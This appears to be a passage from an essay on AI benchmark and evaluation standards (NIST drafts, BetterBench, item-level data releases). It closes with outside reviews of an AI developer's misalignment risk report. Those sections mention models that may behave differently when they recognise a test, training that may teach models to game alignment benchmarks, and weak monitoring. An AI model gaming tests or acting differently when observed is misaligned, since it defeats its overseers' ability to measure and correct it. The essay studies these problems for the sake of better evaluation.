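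| Trivial and human baselines | Choose benchmarks that suit the objective | Consider a human or AI baseline | Internal validity |
| Threshold tied to costs | Consider worst cases when the stakes are high | Choose metrics that suit the use | External validity |
| Stated uncertainty | Report uncertainty and consider publishing item-level results | Repeat runs, plan the number of items and report uncertainty | Internal validity and reproducibility |
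| Limits on claims | Qualify claims | Not covered | External validity |

The trade news site ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and keeping claims within the benchmark's scope. Neither NIST's draft nor the Network's guidance replaces more detailed documents, such as the human-baseline checklist or NIST's AI 800-3 report on statistical models.

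The Network's guidance tells evaluators to read transcripts for signs that a model has exploited a loophole, but it omits a check that takes much less work, which is to run a trivial baseline, such as a program that guesses or does nothing.

Following the guidance exactly can also produce a weak test. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. If the company held out 20% of its 1,000 answers, the final test would include only about ten unsafe ones. A grader that caught eight of the ten would have a recall of 80%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 94%. The company would do better to decide first how many unsafe answers it needs in the final test.

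Each document covers only some companies or some kinds of evaluation. The EU's safety chapter would not apply to a company that only builds a chatbot on someone else's model. The NIST draft covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST says can't meet every evaluation objective. The Network also limits itself to automated tests, and it leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results. It excludes attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and tests of agents, for which it points to the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and other guidance. The company would therefore get little help with its main question, which is whether the results of the test it built mean that its chatbot is safe.

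### Objections to the NIST draft

Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that evaluators rely too heavily on accuracy. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks for separate measures of reliability, meaning how dependably the AI system behaves, not how repeatable the test is.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time on 100 tasks. The first always fails the same 20 tasks, so its users can learn not to give it those. The second has a 20% chance of failing any task on any attempt. If each agent attempted every task five times, the first would succeed every time on 80 tasks and the second on only about 33.

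The NIST draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task. They also reword instructions, simulate software faults, ask agents how confident they are, and rate how much harm each failure would do. They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

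Bad labels distorted some of these measures more than they distorted accuracy. Removing tau-bench tasks with known scoring errors improved nearly all the agents' scores for predicting their own success. A wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups were more concerned about what evaluators choose to measure. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on the alliance's own test of whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas according to race. The alliance found that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, when evaluators defined what to measure. Even a well-run evaluation can miss discrimination if nobody decides to look for it.

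The groups want evaluators to check whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently, and whether its results are worse for some populations. An overall average can hide such differences. In the company's case, suppose 40 of the 50 unsafe answers went to fluent English speakers, and the grader caught 36 of those but only 4 of the 10 that went to other patients. Its recall would be 80% overall, but 90% for fluent English speakers and 40% for the others.

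For high-stakes uses such as housing, lending and healthcare, the groups also ask for human review, field tests and monitoring after release. In the housing test, people who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed. NFHA warns that a vendor may withdraw the model a company uses as its grader. The company would then have to measure a new grader's error rates before comparing new scores with old ones.

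### How often developers meet the conditions

*BetterBench*, an early systematic check by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, dates from 2024, before the NIST draft or the Network's guidance existed. It scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from earlier research and interviews with policymakers, developers, researchers and users. At least two reviewers examined each benchmark and gave it 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion.

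Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks had neither repeated evaluations of the same model nor any report of statistical uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and four more had a script for only some of the results. The benchmarks averaged 10.7 points for design but 6.1 for implementation, which includes code, reproducibility and protection against contamination. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

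*Measuring what Matters* provides broader evidence from 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The search began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, of which 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened these for relevance and kept 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

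| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what it was measuring | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared its benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% figure probably overstates the share of benchmarks with good evidence of validity, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' needs better. Nearly half of the definitions were for abilities or traits with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness.

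The other percentages are also approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their average kappa was 0.524. For a yes-or-no question, this version of kappa would correspond to about 76% agreement. GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 84% on 50 papers that people had labelled, and its mistakes may have excluded some relevant benchmarks. The team also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

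In BetterBench, ten of the 24 benchmarks repeated their evaluations or reported uncertainty. That share is higher than the 16.0%, but BetterBench favoured widely used benchmarks and counted repeated runs as well as statistical tests. Both studies suggest that most developers left out information readers need to judge whether a lead is real. Neither study can show whether the new standards have changed this, because both cover work published no later than 2024.

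### Publishing the results for every item

Outsiders can check very few of the conditions if a developer publishes only a total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators normally publish each test item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score, in a common format. The NIST draft covers part of this. According to the Princeton researchers, NIST asks evaluators to consider reporting item-level results and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

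To show that this is feasible, the researchers who proposed it built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. They used it to look for faulty questions by checking whether models that did well on the rest of a test also did well on each question. For one MMLU question, this correlation was 0.84, so the question separated strong models from weak ones very well. For two others, it was close to zero or negative, which can be a sign of a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. An auditor would still have to read those questions, but could start with the most suspicious ones.

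The archive also showed that models' scores on Task 15 of bAbI, a set of reasoning puzzles, depended partly on which animals the models tended to name, as well as on their ability to make deductions. In this task, a model reads which animals are afraid of which and that, for example, Emily is a wolf, and then has to answer what Emily is afraid of. The team grouped questions that the same models tended to get right, and the groups largely matched the answer word. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another.

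One objection is that publishing test items makes it easier for them to end up in training data. According to the proposal, developers can filter out items they know about, and evaluators can hold some items back, restrict access or delay publication. Filtering depends on developers' good faith, as canary strings do, so the evaluators' precautions seem more useful. Evaluators could also publish item-level scores under code numbers, without the questions. Readers could not then check whether the labels were right, but they could make paired comparisons and, if the codes showed which questions were related, calculate clustered standard errors.

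Patients' messages are private, so the company might compromise by publishing a code number for each answer, along with the medicine, both clinicians' marks, the panel's verdict and the grader's probability. A hospital could then apply its own decision threshold and see how often the clinicians disagreed. Independent clinicians would need confidential access to the answers themselves to check the panel's verdicts.

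The other objection is the extra work. Evaluators already have the responses, so they don't need to rerun the models, but they have to convert, check and upload the data. Someone also has to maintain a shared archive, which, according to the proposal, will take continuing effort from many groups.

### Can a checklist certify a metric?

Supporters can point out that fixed minimum conditions are easy to check and hard to evade, and that they make results easier to compare. If every developer must publish an interval, none can argue that its test doesn't need one. A developer who instead justifies each claim separately can choose which evidence to discuss.

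Reuel and colleagues accept that developers could game BetterBench by meeting only the easiest criteria, but argue that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none. That is probably true, but readers may trust such a benchmark more than they should. BetterBench weights every criterion equally, so naming a contact person earns as many points as reporting statistical uncertainty.

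Critics' deeper objection to checklists is that people use one score for many purposes. Suppose the company has checked its grader against clinicians, used held-out data and reported its intervals. At a decision threshold of 10%, the grader is worth using when 5% of answers are unsafe but not when only 0.5% are. A checklist for the company's original test would be the same in both cases.

People can also meet a requirement without having good evidence. A requirement to compare a grader with human judgement doesn't set a minimum level of agreement, so the company could meet it by citing 94% agreement, even though a program that never flags anything would score 95%. BetterBench checks whether developers describe how a test relates to the ability they want to measure, but not whether they are right, because, as Reuel and colleagues explain, that would require detailed analysis by experts in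 each field. BBQ was one of the 24 benchmarks they assessed, and their criteria could not have revealed that its accuracy scores are more closely related to reasoning than to bias. Likewise, GPQA's relatively good score doesn't justify the inflated claims about reasoning that people have based on it.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) also supports tailoring evidence to each use. It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals, because AI systems have too many uses for one fixed approach. However, two organisations that design their own assessments may produce results that are not comparable.

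As a compromise, *Measuring what Matters* recommends that developers publish a completed checklist and explain every item they skipped. Readers can then see what is missing and judge whether it matters for their purpose.

A checklist is most useful for rejecting bad metrics. If the company can't say whether its engineers tuned the grader on the test answers, that is reason enough to distrust the score. But a completed checklist doesn't establish that the grader suits a particular hospital. That requires an argument about the hospital's patients, its costs and the alternatives.

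Cost is a good reason to treat some conditions differently from others. The Network leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize, and whether cheaper versions of tests are good enough. Calculating an interval or scoring a do-nothing program takes minutes, so evaluators have little excuse for leaving these out. Expert labels are much more expensive. If a clinician needs three minutes to judge an answer, having two clinicians each label the same 1,000 answers would take 100 hours in total. Standards could reasonably require the quick checks of everyone and more expensive evidence where errors could do more harm, much as the civil society groups propose.

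### An outside review of a safety claim

An argument for a claim is a safeguard only if someone independent examines it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. To support the claim about missed misalignment, the report cites Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way the current models were trained, and direct tests of their alignment.

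Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic may therefore have reached the right conclusion with too little evidence for some of its reasons. This matters because limited abilities will offer less protection as models improve.

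The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose an assessment has a 90% chance of producing a low-risk result when the risk is low, and a 60% chance when the risk is high. If low and high risk seemed equally likely beforehand, a low-risk result would raise the probability that the risk is low only from 50% to 60%.

An assessment might miss a problem because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report. The Network advises evaluators to report any case in which a model mentions that it is being tested, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Using new, secret questions doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen.

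Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Cotra worries that plans for outsiders to verify and audit safety claims are premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. On this view, a checklist for such claims would have to wait for better measurement methods, and outside reviewers can only judge companies' arguments.

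Reviewers' judgement depends on what they can see. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

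METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of AI automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR had much greater access for its next review of this subject, including to extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

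According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence, but readers, who lack METR's access, cannot check most of that evidence themselves.
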